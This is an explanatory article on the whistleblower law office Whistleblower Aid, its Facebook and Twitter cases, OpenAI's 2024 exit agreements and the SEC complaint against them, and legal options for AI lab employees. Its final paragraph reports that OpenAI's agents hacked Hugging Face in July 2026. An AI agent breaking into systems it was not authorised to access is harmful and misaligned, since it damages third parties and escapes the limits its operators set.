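# Whistleblower Aid's outreach to employees of frontier AI labs

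## Before 2024: how Whistleblower Aid works and its technology cases

Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit law office in Washington, D.C., that represents whistleblowers without charging them legal fees. It started with government employees and became widely known in 2021 as counsel to Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to regulators, Congress and the press. It is now also open to employees of frontier AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that develop the most capable general AI models. Little about its outreach to them is public. The fullest document is a profile on the website of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-founded nonprofit that directs AI insiders to legal and other help, and no Whistleblower Aid campaign specifically for AI staff has come to light. Its Facebook and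 Twitter cases are therefore the starting point for understanding how it might handle a disclosure from an AI lab.

John Tye, one of Whistleblower Aid's two founders, had been a whistleblower himself. In 2014, as the State Department's section chief for internet freedom, he objected to surveillance under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. He complained to the department's inspector general, met congressional staff, and let the government review his newspaper article before it ran. He told Washingtonian (2017) that he had been lucky because he was a lawyer, knew people at the American Civil Liberties Union, and had the $13,000 that representation cost. In September 2017 he and Mark Zaid, the national security lawyer who had represented him, opened Whistleblower Aid so that other people would not need the same luck. According to tax filings on Siviq, a website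 that reproduces nonprofit returns, the legal entity is a Louisiana corporation from 2009 called Values United, which lay dormant until 2017 and still files under that name.

Whistleblower Aid first intended to serve federal employees, contractors and members of the military, as Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources* reported at the time. By September 2019, Tye was representing Signe Swenson, a former fundraiser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the controversy over the institute's ties to Jeffrey Epstein, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, ‘Whistleblower Aid’ Sees Uptick in Informants* (2019). Whistleblower Aid also supported the intelligence official whose complaint about a call between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky led to Trump's first impeachment. That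 case led some people to see the organization as partisan. InfluenceWatch's *Whistleblower Aid*, a critical profile, disputes its claim to be nonpartisan, arguing that it opened in response to perceived threats from the Trump administration.

Libby Liu has been the office's chief executive since April 2021. She had been president of Radio Free Asia for 14 years and led the founding of the Open Technology Fund, which pays for privacy tools such as Signal and Tor. Tye stayed on as chief disclosure officer.

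### The founding rule

Whistleblower Aid helps people report wrongdoing lawfully and refuses to help anyone leak classified information. In Government Executive's *New Whistleblower Group Offers Legal Alternative to Leaking* (2017), Zaid described the office as "a legal alternative to illicit leaking". A government client with secret material goes to an inspector general, a cleared investigator or a congressional committee, and does not send the material to the lawyers.

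The rule gives company employees less guidance than it seems to. On what appears to be a copy of its older website, Whistleblower Aid defined leaking as disclosing "classified or confidential information" to someone without legal authority to receive it, but its promise never to help covers only classified information. Company papers are rarely classified. Contracts are usually what restrict technology workers from talking to journalists, and Zaid was more guarded about those. In an October 2021 interview with Gizmodo, he listed nondisclosure agreements and proprietary information among the pitfalls that can expose a private-sector whistleblower to civil or criminal penalties, and said the office's job was to steer clients around them "as much as possible".

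### Basic legal terms

A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. For example, a federal employee makes one by giving a congressional committee evidence of illegal spending. According to an advocacy group's statement republished in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nonpartisan Whistleblower Advocacy Group Defends Grassley's Arctic Frost Whistleblowers*, this protection dates to a 1912 statute, and a later law can shield even public disclosures by federal employees unless the information is classified or a statute bars its release. Company employees have no such general protection. Whether they are protected depends on what they report and to whom. Their best-known option is to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law and pays awards to some whistleblowers.

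*Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion or other punishment for making a disclosure. Zaid told Gizmodo that an inspector general had found that an official illegally retaliated against Andrew Bakaj, a former intelligence officer who is now Whistleblower Aid's chief legal counsel.

A *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing an employer's confidential information. An engineer who emails internal test results to a newspaper probably breaches one. But if the same engineer takes evidence of securities fraud to the SEC, SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids the company from impeding that communication, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC brought a record 11 actions under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

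A *nondisparagement agreement* is broader in one respect because it forbids criticising a company even using only public facts. A former employee who has signed one could breach it by writing a blog post that calls the company reckless and cites only newspaper articles.

*Attorney-client privilege* keeps confidential what a client and a lawyer say to each other for the purpose of legal advice. If an employee asks a lawyer whether a memo is evidence of fraud, the employer cannot normally force either of them to reveal the conversation. The memo itself does not become privileged just because the lawyer has seen it. The Government Accountability Project, another whistleblower law group, explains that the privilege also covers prospective clients who have only applied for help. Whistleblower Aid therefore advises people to contact its lawyers before raising a concern with an employer, who owes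 the employee no confidentiality.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on the team that dealt with election misinformation, which the company dissolved after the November 2020 US election. She and Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed in a December 2022 conversation that they had known each other for about two years, which would mean they met around the time of the election (Tech Policy Press, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*).

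Haugen was in contact with the reporter before she had lawyers. *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook ‘Chooses Profits Over Safety’* (Mac and Kang, 2021), in the *New York Times*, reports that she reached Tye through a mutual connection in spring 2021. She told him that she had access to tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, and asked for legal protection and a way to release them. Tye took the case and gave her the alias "Sean". She left Facebook in May. Whistleblower Aid's model client therefore did not quite follow the order of events it recommends, in which the employee talks to a lawyer before doing anything risky.

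Between September and October 2021 the documents went out along separate channels:

- **The SEC** received at least eight complaints with internal documents attached. Tye told Gizmodo that they covered hate speech, the effect of Instagram on teenage girls, thin review of content in languages other than English, and Facebook's role in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, among other subjects.
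- **Congress** received redacted copies, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October.
- **The *Wall Street Journal*** published a series of reports from September, and a group of almost 20 news outlets followed in late October.

In the SEC complaints, the lawyers presented Haugen's concerns as misstatements to investors. They did so because harm to teenagers is not a securities violation, but telling investors that a product is safer than internal research shows may well be. The argument works only if there are investors, a statement to them, and documents that contradict that statement.

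It also marks the limit of her legal protection. Bakaj, who was also representing her, had good grounds for calling the SEC filings "lawful, protected disclosures" in Tech Newsday's *Experts* (2021). The securities whistleblower laws protect reports to the SEC and certain other recipients, but they don't cover giving the same papers to a newspaper. Haugen had already resigned, so Facebook could not dismiss her, but it could have sued her for breach of contract. A company spokesperson did call the documents stolen. AIWI's case study *Frances Haugen* reports that Facebook took no legal action, and that some observers thought a lawsuit would have hurt the company more than it helped. Because Facebook chose not to sue, no court ruled on whether it had the right to.

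Whistleblower Aid hired three law firms, a public relations firm and temporary staff to redact the documents for Congress, and it paid for Haugen's flights to Washington. Its lawyers and media advisers prepared her for testimony and interviews. Its public appeal, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*, raised $67,114 from 1,071 donors, about 3% of what the office spent in 2021, so larger donors must have covered most of the cost. The journalist Greenwald, in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, a hostile account of the campaign's donors, cites Haugen's statement to the *New York Times* that her own Bitcoin wealth let her limit nonprofit help to travel and similar costs. Most employees who leave a job don't have such wealth to live on, and AIWI's profile of the office, *Whistleblower Aid*, lists financial support for clients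 as something it does not offer.

The professional support Haugen received seems likely to have helped her story reach more people. The Columbia Journalism Review compared her with Sophie Zhang, an earlier Facebook whistleblower whose disclosures had drawn less attention, and quoted the reporter on Zhang's story as saying that "the playing field was not level". However, two cases are weak evidence, and Haugen also had a huge cache of documents.

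Haugen's disclosures drew wide attention, but their results were mixed. Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, paused work on a version of Instagram for younger users. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation, and Ohio's attorney general sued on behalf of investors. AIWI credits the disclosures with contributing to the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Haugen said in 2022 that Meta had made few meaningful changes, and AIWI's list of outcomes includes no SEC penalty from her complaints.

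Whistleblower Aid later took on more clients from Meta. Joohn Choe, a Facebook contractor, filed complaints through the organization in December 2021 and February 2022, alleging that Meta had broken US sanctions by letting pro-Russian rebels spread propaganda. In 2025, Whistleblower Aid represented Meta staff in a disclosure about virtual reality.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", had been Twitter's head of security. In 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company, he alleged serious failures in its security, privacy and infrastructure. According to AIWI's profile, Whistleblower Aid sent his disclosures to the SEC, the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several congressional committees. Such allegations could concern all three agencies, since the SEC handles false statements to investors, the FTC handles broken privacy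 promises to users, and the Justice Department handles possible crimes.

Katz Banks Kumin, a Washington firm that specialises in whistleblower and employment law, acted as co-counsel and helped to submit the disclosures. The two had worked together before. Whistleblower Aid's 2020 tax return records a payment of $77,475 to the firm under its earlier name, Katz Marshall and Banks. AIWI wrote its profile to introduce the office to potential clients, so it is a fair guide to who received Zatko's material, but it can't be used to judge whether he was right.

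### Money and capacity

Clients pay nothing except, according to AIWI's profile, a small contingency share of any SEC award. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, so a successful case can bring in a substantial sum, but few cases end in an award and the wait can last years. Donations and foundation grants provide nearly all of Whistleblower Aid's funding. Pierre Omidyar's foundation gave $150,000 in 2020, the year before the Haugen case, according to The Week's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook*. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists later grants of $200,000 each from the Democracy Fund and the Endeavor Foundation.

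The annual figures, from ProPublica's *Values United*, show how uneven that income is.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,458,218 | $2,017,501 | $440,717 |
| 2021 | $2,194,006 | $2,294,363 | −$100,357 |
| 2022 | $3,716,490 | $2,054,499 | $1,661,991 |
| 2023 | $1,256,759 | $1,893,540 | −$636,781 |
| 2024 | $1,362,547 | $2,141,858 | −$779,311 |

Revenue peaked in the year after Haugen's testimony and then fell by two thirds. Contributions made up 97.9% of revenue in 2024. In September 2026, Grantable's *Values United* still listed no return later than the one for 2024, so Whistleblower Aid's finances since then are unknown.

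The 2024 deficit somewhat overstates how much cash the organisation lost. The expenses included $245,967 in interest on loans from its own officers and directors, which it added to its debts instead of paying out, according to the return on Siviq. Cash fell by about $146,000, to $769,454, enough for only four or five months of spending at the 2024 rate.

Whistleblower Aid's tax return doesn't give a number of clients, so we can only guess at its caseload. In 2024 it had eight employees, not all of them lawyers, and spent $273,804 on outside legal fees. At an assumed $500 an hour, that pays for roughly 550 hours, less than a third of one lawyer's working year. In 2020, by comparison, it gave law firms $500,117 in grants for whistleblower work, on top of other legal fees. An office of this size can probably advise a fair number of people briefly. Haugen's disclosure involved three law firms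 and a publicity team. Whistleblower Aid could perhaps handle one or two disclosures of that scale at a time, and only with co-counsel or new donations.

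## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and where Whistleblower Aid stood

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatening to take away equity they had already earned if they refused. The news led to an open letter from AI lab employees in June and a complaint to the SEC that became public in July. Other lawyers handled both. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the letter's signatories for free, and the Washington firm Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto represented the people who complained to the SEC. Whistleblower Aid, Liu, Tye and Bakaj have made no known public statements about the agreements, the letter or the complaint. AIWI's undated profile of the office explains its interest in AI only in general terms, calling AI "a critical technology that deserves the public's eye".

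### How the agreements worked

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, which waived legal claims against the company, along with nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms. In a passage quoted by Futurism, Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, wrote that the terms banned criticism of OpenAI for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. People who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

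This was a powerful threat because OpenAI employees often received most of their pay as equity. OpenAI was a private company, so they couldn't sell it on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell to investors. In documents that Vox obtained, OpenAI put the equity at risk in two ways. In a separation letter, it told departing employees to sign the release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. After one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new paperwork warning that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own the equity, but he might never be able to sell it.

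In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time. Whistleblower Aid usually advises people to speak to a lawyer before doing anything risky. That would have been hard to do within a week, especially if the lawyer had to understand both private-company equity and whistleblower law.

The ban covered even criticism that revealed no secrets. Piper's example, quoted by Whistleblower Network News, was a former employee telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published research paper is poor.

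It isn't clear that a court would have enforced all this, but few employees would have wanted to risk millions of dollars to find out. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and letting people keep what they have already earned arguably gives them nothing. OpenAI could have replied that the incorporation documents of the company holding its employees' equity gave it wide discretion to cancel that equity, so a promise not to cancel it was worth something.

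### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams, where he focused on forecasting. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had refused to sign the exit agreement. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

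If he had signed, he would have kept the equity but lost the right to criticise OpenAI or to explain why he was keeping quiet. By refusing, he took on no new obligations, and he wrote that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". But he had also signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, so although he could call the company reckless, turning down the exit agreement did not make it lawful for him to publish its internal test results.

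OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Vox's article, Piper later said. The company soon told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so he seems to have kept his. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit media coverage for the company's retreat and say the law offered him little protection. The terms had stayed hidden because people who signed could not mention the agreement, so outsiders learned of it only when someone refused to sign.

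### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the provision on cancelling equity. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested otherwise. His signature was on the April 2023 incorporation documents that allowed the company to take equity back. This doesn't prove he had read every clause, but it makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about the provision.

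On 23 May the company went further. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports three commitments:

- OpenAI would not cancel vested equity if former employees spoke out.
- It would remove nondisparagement terms from its exit paperwork.
- It would release former employees from existing nondisparagement terms, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

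In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg wrote that the release covered a majority of past employees, which implies that some remained under the ban. Confidentiality obligations stayed in place. On tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been eligible to sell and that the company did not expect this to change.

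Five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them from the ban, according to AIWI, which also cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Others may have been released without saying so publicly. One former employee, after receiving the release, asked human resources for permission to mention the old agreement because its secrecy clause still seemed to apply.

Anthropic had used similar terms. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June, and that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other lab could still propose an equally broad contract.

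### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, were anonymous. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

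The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no punishing such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- freedom to raise concerns with the public as well, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

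The last principle is the most demanding because it would sometimes protect an employee who gives confidential material to the press. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first, but said employees should be free to go public until then.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A lab's internal tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks if a user gets around its safeguards. Under pressure from competitors, the lab releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee quietly reports this to a government agency and loses their job. Bullock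 and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any legal remedy under the law as it stood in mid-2025, because it was so uncertain whether the lab had broken any law.

Whistleblower Aid's approach with Haugen might work in that example, but only because the lab misrepresented its tests, which may have misled investors. If the lab had released the same model and said nothing false about it, an SEC complaint would be much weaker, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

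Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the letter and the accompanying interviews offered few specifics. Kokotajlo made one concrete allegation in the *New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton acknowledged that the signatories' contracts might have stopped them from saying more, which is plausible because they were still subject to confidentiality agreements. Even so, the public had little evidence for judging their warnings.

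OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee led by board members. Neither met the signatories' demand for a body independent of the company.

### The complaint to the SEC

The complaint was narrower than the letter. Its central claim was that the contracts were illegal, so the complainants did not have to prove that any AI model was dangerous. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed it, and on 1 July 2024 their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, urging an immediate investigation. The *Washington Post* obtained the lawyers' letter from a congressional source and reported it on 13 July.

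Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's whistleblower programme. The main rule at issue was SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bans impeding reports to the SEC. Merely threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, which applies to any "person", including companies not listed on a stock exchange.

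The law firm KKC's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations. For each, the letter to Gensler cited earlier SEC orders against other companies.

| Alleged contract term | Likely effect on an employee | One of the SEC orders cited |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on disparagement with no exception for reports to the SEC | Reporting fraud could breach the contract | Brink's, 2022 |
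| Company consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The employee has to alert the employer first | KBR, 2015 |
| Secrecy about the agreement itself | Regulators are less likely to learn of an unlawful term | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 |
| A waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee loses the financial reason to take the risk | BlueLinx, 2016 |

Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week, mentions a further allegation that employees had to notify OpenAI when they communicated with regulators. The complaint and its exhibits remain confidential, so the public knows about these terms mainly from the complainants' side.

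The SEC's first case about improper nondisclosure agreements was against KBR, an engineering and government services contractor. The SEC penalised KBR over a confidentiality statement it had drafted before the Dodd-Frank Act existed, even though the company had agreed to fix the wording and contact employees who had signed it. OpenAI had already changed its own paperwork in May, and the complainants' lawyers cited the KBR case to argue that this should not protect it from a sanction. The precedent is relevant but not conclusive, because it was an SEC order rather than a court ruling and the agency can choose which cases to pursue.

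The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to tell past and current employees about their right to report violations. Telling employees may have mattered most to people who had signed, because a former employee who still believes an invalid clause is binding will probably obey it.

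In a reply reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. This directly addressed one of the four alleged violations but did not specifically answer the claims about prior consent, secrecy or awards. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October.

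Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reported. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had obtained a copy of the letter to Gensler, sent his own questions on 1 August and requested answers by 15 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees wanting to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that period. The second question was a good test of the prior consent claim, because a record of such requests would suggest that employees thought they needed permission.

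According to AIWI's account, which covers events into 2026, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated and closed the matter without announcing it.

### What such a contract can and cannot forbid

An engineer who signed OpenAI's old exit agreement and was never released from it may know of internal tests like those in Bullock and Arnold's example. Whether the engineer can lawfully talk about them depends mostly on who the engineer tells.

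The engineer can almost certainly ask a lawyer what the agreement means, despite the clause that made its existence secret. A court would be unlikely to let a contract stop people from getting legal advice about it, and attorney-client privilege keeps the conversation confidential. Handing over technical documents is riskier. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from trade secret liability when they give a secret to a lawyer or government official in confidence, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The safest first step is therefore to describe the problem in general terms and ask the lawyer what to do about the documents.

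If the engineer has evidence that OpenAI misled investors, the contract cannot stop them from reporting it to the SEC. Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* adds that an employer can't make staff waive the right to file a whistleblower claim with the SEC. The engineer doesn't need OpenAI's permission and doesn't have to tell the company.

**Other government agencies.** Encode, an AI policy group, says in its guide *Whistleblower Protections* that a nondisclosure agreement can't prevent people from reporting unlawful activity to the government. Bullock and Arnold are more cautious, writing that there is "some chance" that a company would fail to enforce a contract against a genuine whistleblower, and that the threat of a lawsuit could discourage people even if the company would lose. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of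 law to the government or inside the company. But it does not cover reports of serious dangers that break no law, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. California's SB 53 has partly filled that gap since the start of 2026.

The contract has the most force against disclosures to the public. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, sharply restricted nondisparagement terms in severance agreements. However, IT Brew (2024) notes that the decision doesn't apply to supervisors, and it concerns employees' right to discuss their working conditions, so it may well not cover a blog post about a model's ability to plan cyberattacks. If the engineer gave the test results to a newspaper, OpenAI could sue for breach of confidentiality, and the company's 2024 promise to stop enforcing nondisparagement terms would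 not be a defence.

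## From 2025: what Whistleblower Aid offers and advises AI lab employees

The main guide to what Whistleblower Aid offers AI staff is its profile in AIWI's Contact Hub, a directory of groups that help whistleblowers. The profile is undated but probably comes from mid-2025, because it uses AIWI's old name, OAISIS, and describes the Daniel Berulis case as recent. Berulis alleged in spring 2025 that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken sensitive data from the National Labor Relations Board. Whistleblower Aid's own contact page doesn't mention AI, and there is no known talk, interview or web page in which its staff address AI employees.

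### What the office provides

About half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in technology, including the Facebook and Twitter cases and one from Airbnb. The profile names no client from a frontier AI lab, though there may have been one, since lawyers can't reveal clients who want to stay anonymous.

Whistleblower Aid could get help with technical questions from AIWI. According to the profile, it is "aligned to integrate" the experts of Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent specialists questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer might ask, for example, whether a certain kind of test is enough to show that a model can't help build a weapon. This seems to mean that Whistleblower Aid is willing to use these experts, but there is no public example of it doing so.

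The office's own staff handle first contact, security, technical help with evidence, media work, psychological support and support after a case ends. Its lawyers share the legal work with an outside network. It provides everything on AIWI's list except money. *Our Services*, apparently a copy of Whistleblower Aid's older website, said the organization hoped to offer some clients temporary help with rent or a mortgage, so it has either dropped that plan or never had the funds for it.

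This matters because free lawyers remove only part of the cost. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* puts the usual legal bill in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000, and a lab employee who loses a job also loses a salary and any unvested equity. Three other groups on that page do give grants. LASST, which runs a legal defence fund for people who speak up about AI safety, pays only legal costs. Psst.org and The Signals Network can also pay living expenses during proceedings. AIWI lists Peiter Zatko, a Whistleblower Aid client, among the people these groups have supported, so being a client doesn't seem to rule out their help.

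### How to make contact

Whistleblower Aid's first advice is to talk to a lawyer before doing anything else. Its *Security & Trust* page, also from the older site, warns that many whistleblowers regret having waited. One reason to get advice early is that the order of events can decide whether the law protects someone. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Suppose an engineer tells a manager that the lab is misleading its investors, and the lab fires her two days later. If she had not yet reported to the SEC, she has no retaliation claim under that act, which a lawyer could have told her before she spoke to the manager.

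The second step is to use a secure channel. Whistleblower Aid's *SecureDrop*, its current contact page, recommends the system of that name, which many newspapers also use to receive anonymous tips. The instructions are strict:

- Use a personal computer, never one that belongs to the employer.
- Connect through Wi-Fi with no link to you or your employer, such as a coffee shop's in a different neighbourhood.
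- Install Tor Browser, which hides the user's internet address, and open the SecureDrop address only there, because typing it into an ordinary browser leaves a record.

Whistleblower Aid advises anyone who suspects that their computer is compromised to consider buying a cheap one with cash. It tells people not to contact its office if they can't follow the steps exactly or doubt that they can avoid surveillance. Attorney-client privilege only keeps the content of a conversation from an employer in a legal dispute. It doesn't stop a security team from noticing that a work laptop visited a whistleblower law firm's website. Most AI engineers would find Tor easy to use, but their employers are probably better than most companies at monitoring their own networks.

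The first message should set out what happened and when, who is responsible, how the sender knows, whom they have already told, and whether they have suffered retaliation or are in any legal proceedings. The sender doesn't have to give a name. If the matter is urgent, they can add a number for the encrypted messaging app Signal, but the lawyers won't call someone who leaves a number without describing the problem.

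Before signing anything, the sender has to prove who they are. The lawyers need a name to check that they don't already represent someone on the other side, and they need to know that the sender isn't an impostor. Whistleblower Aid says it cannot give legal advice to anyone whose identity it hasn't verified. The "anonymous intake" in AIWI's profile therefore lets an engineer describe the problem and learn whether the office is interested, but the engineer has to give a name before getting any advice. Someone who isn't ready for that could start with LASST, Psst.org or The Signals Network, all of which, according to AIWI, can hold a first consultation anonymously. Even after giving the lawyers a name, some clients can stay anonymous to others when they go ahead with a complaint.

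The last step is the retainer, the agreement by which a lawyer takes on a client. Whistleblower Aid does not represent the sender until both have signed it, however many messages they have exchanged. Those messages are still privileged, but nobody is tracking the sender's deadlines or answering the employer's letters. This is normal practice, and The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* contains the same warning. Whistleblower Aid generally tells people within two weeks if it is turning them down, but some of OpenAI's exit offers in 2024 expired after seven days. If an employee had sent a message on the first day and waited for an answer, the offer could have expired before they learned that they had no lawyer.

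Signing doesn't commit the client to a disclosure. Whistleblower Aid promises never to publicise what a client said if they decide not to go forward. It does not generally defend people against criminal charges. Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, so an engineer charged with taking files would need a different lawyer.

### Safety concerns without law-breaking

AIWI's profile seems to contradict itself about which cases the office takes. It lists "No clear law-breaking but with significant public interest" as a type of case that fits, but excludes cases with "no suspected law-breaking". The most natural reading is that an employee needs some reason to suspect that somebody broke a law, but doesn't have to prove it or even know which law applies.

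Other descriptions are looser. In the same profile, the office invites people with evidence of "threats to public safety". On its contact page it asks for a claim of "waste, fraud, abuse or illegality", and on the older services page it promised to consider issues from "any area of U.S. law or policy". Abuse and bad policy can both be legal, but only the exclusion deals directly with cases where nobody suspects a violation, so it is probably the best guide. The office can also refuse any case.

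If an employee learns that their lab falsely told investors it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, that clearly counts as suspected fraud.

The second finds that the lab skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework. This isn't obviously illegal, but it might amount to deceiving customers, and since the start of 2026 it might also breach California's SB 53. A lawyer could reasonably suspect a violation, so "no clear law-breaking" seems meant to include cases like this.

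The third employee works at a lab that has kept its promises and misled nobody, but believes the lab's next model will be too dangerous to build. If Whistleblower Aid applied the wording literally, it would turn this person away.

Many of safety researchers' worries about AI are like the third employee's. New laws may not entirely solve the problem either. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that protecting reports about public health might cover some catastrophic risks, but would less clearly cover others, such as dangerously persuasive AI systems.

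The third employee should probably write to Whistleblower Aid anyway. Engineers are not good judges of what is illegal, and a lawyer may spot a false statement to investors in what looks to the engineer like a purely technical problem. Asking is free and the message is privileged. But LASST may be the better first call, because its fund is specifically for AI safety. Psst.org also offers The Safe, a service that can match one worker's concerns with those of others for a possible joint disclosure.

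### Employees in California and London

Whistleblower Aid's lawyers are admitted to practise in the District of Columbia, Maryland, New York and Connecticut. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London.

Where a lawyer is licensed hardly matters for a complaint to the SEC or a disclosure to Congress. Both are federal, so a New York lawyer can handle them for a client in San Francisco. It matters more in disputes over the employee's job or contract. If a lab fires someone in California, the claim will often rest on California law, and a California lawyer would have to bring it in the state's courts. In The Tech Worker Handbook's *Fifteen lessons learned*, Ifeoma Ozoma, who blew the whistle on Pinterest, advises people to check that their lawyer is licensed in the state where their claim is. A lab employee in California should therefore ask at the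 start who the local co-counsel would be and who would pay them.

An employee in London would also need a British lawyer. Whistleblower Aid works with co-counsel on international cases, and it could still take evidence about Google DeepMind to the SEC because DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded in the United States. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 treats danger to someone's health or safety as a separate ground for protection, so a worker can qualify without alleging that anyone broke the law. The third employee might therefore have a stronger position in London than in many American states.

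### The case for helping AI insiders

AIWI's profile gives Whistleblower Aid's reason for caring about AI in a single sentence: the technology is critical, and opening it to public view fits the office's mission. AIWI may have written or edited that sentence. As an argument for helping lab employees, it needs something like these steps:

1. AI is a critical technology.
2. The public should be able to scrutinise critical technologies.
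3. It can't do this properly without information that only insiders have.
4. Helping insiders to disclose that information lawfully does more good than harm.
5. So Whistleblower Aid should help AI insiders.

The first two premises are in the sentence itself. The third comes from others, including the signatories of the Right to Warn letter and AIWI, which argues that many risks will be visible only to insiders. The fourth underlies all of Whistleblower Aid's work, but the office has not publicly defended it for AI. The sentence doesn't depend on AI being especially dangerous. WHISPeR, another legal group in AIWI's directory, gives the more specific reason that AI has little regulation or accountability.

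The third premise is mostly right but too strong. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and how OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Outsiders can sometimes find out for themselves, but Hugging Face did so because it was the victim. Insiders have a better chance of raising the alarm before anyone gets hurt.

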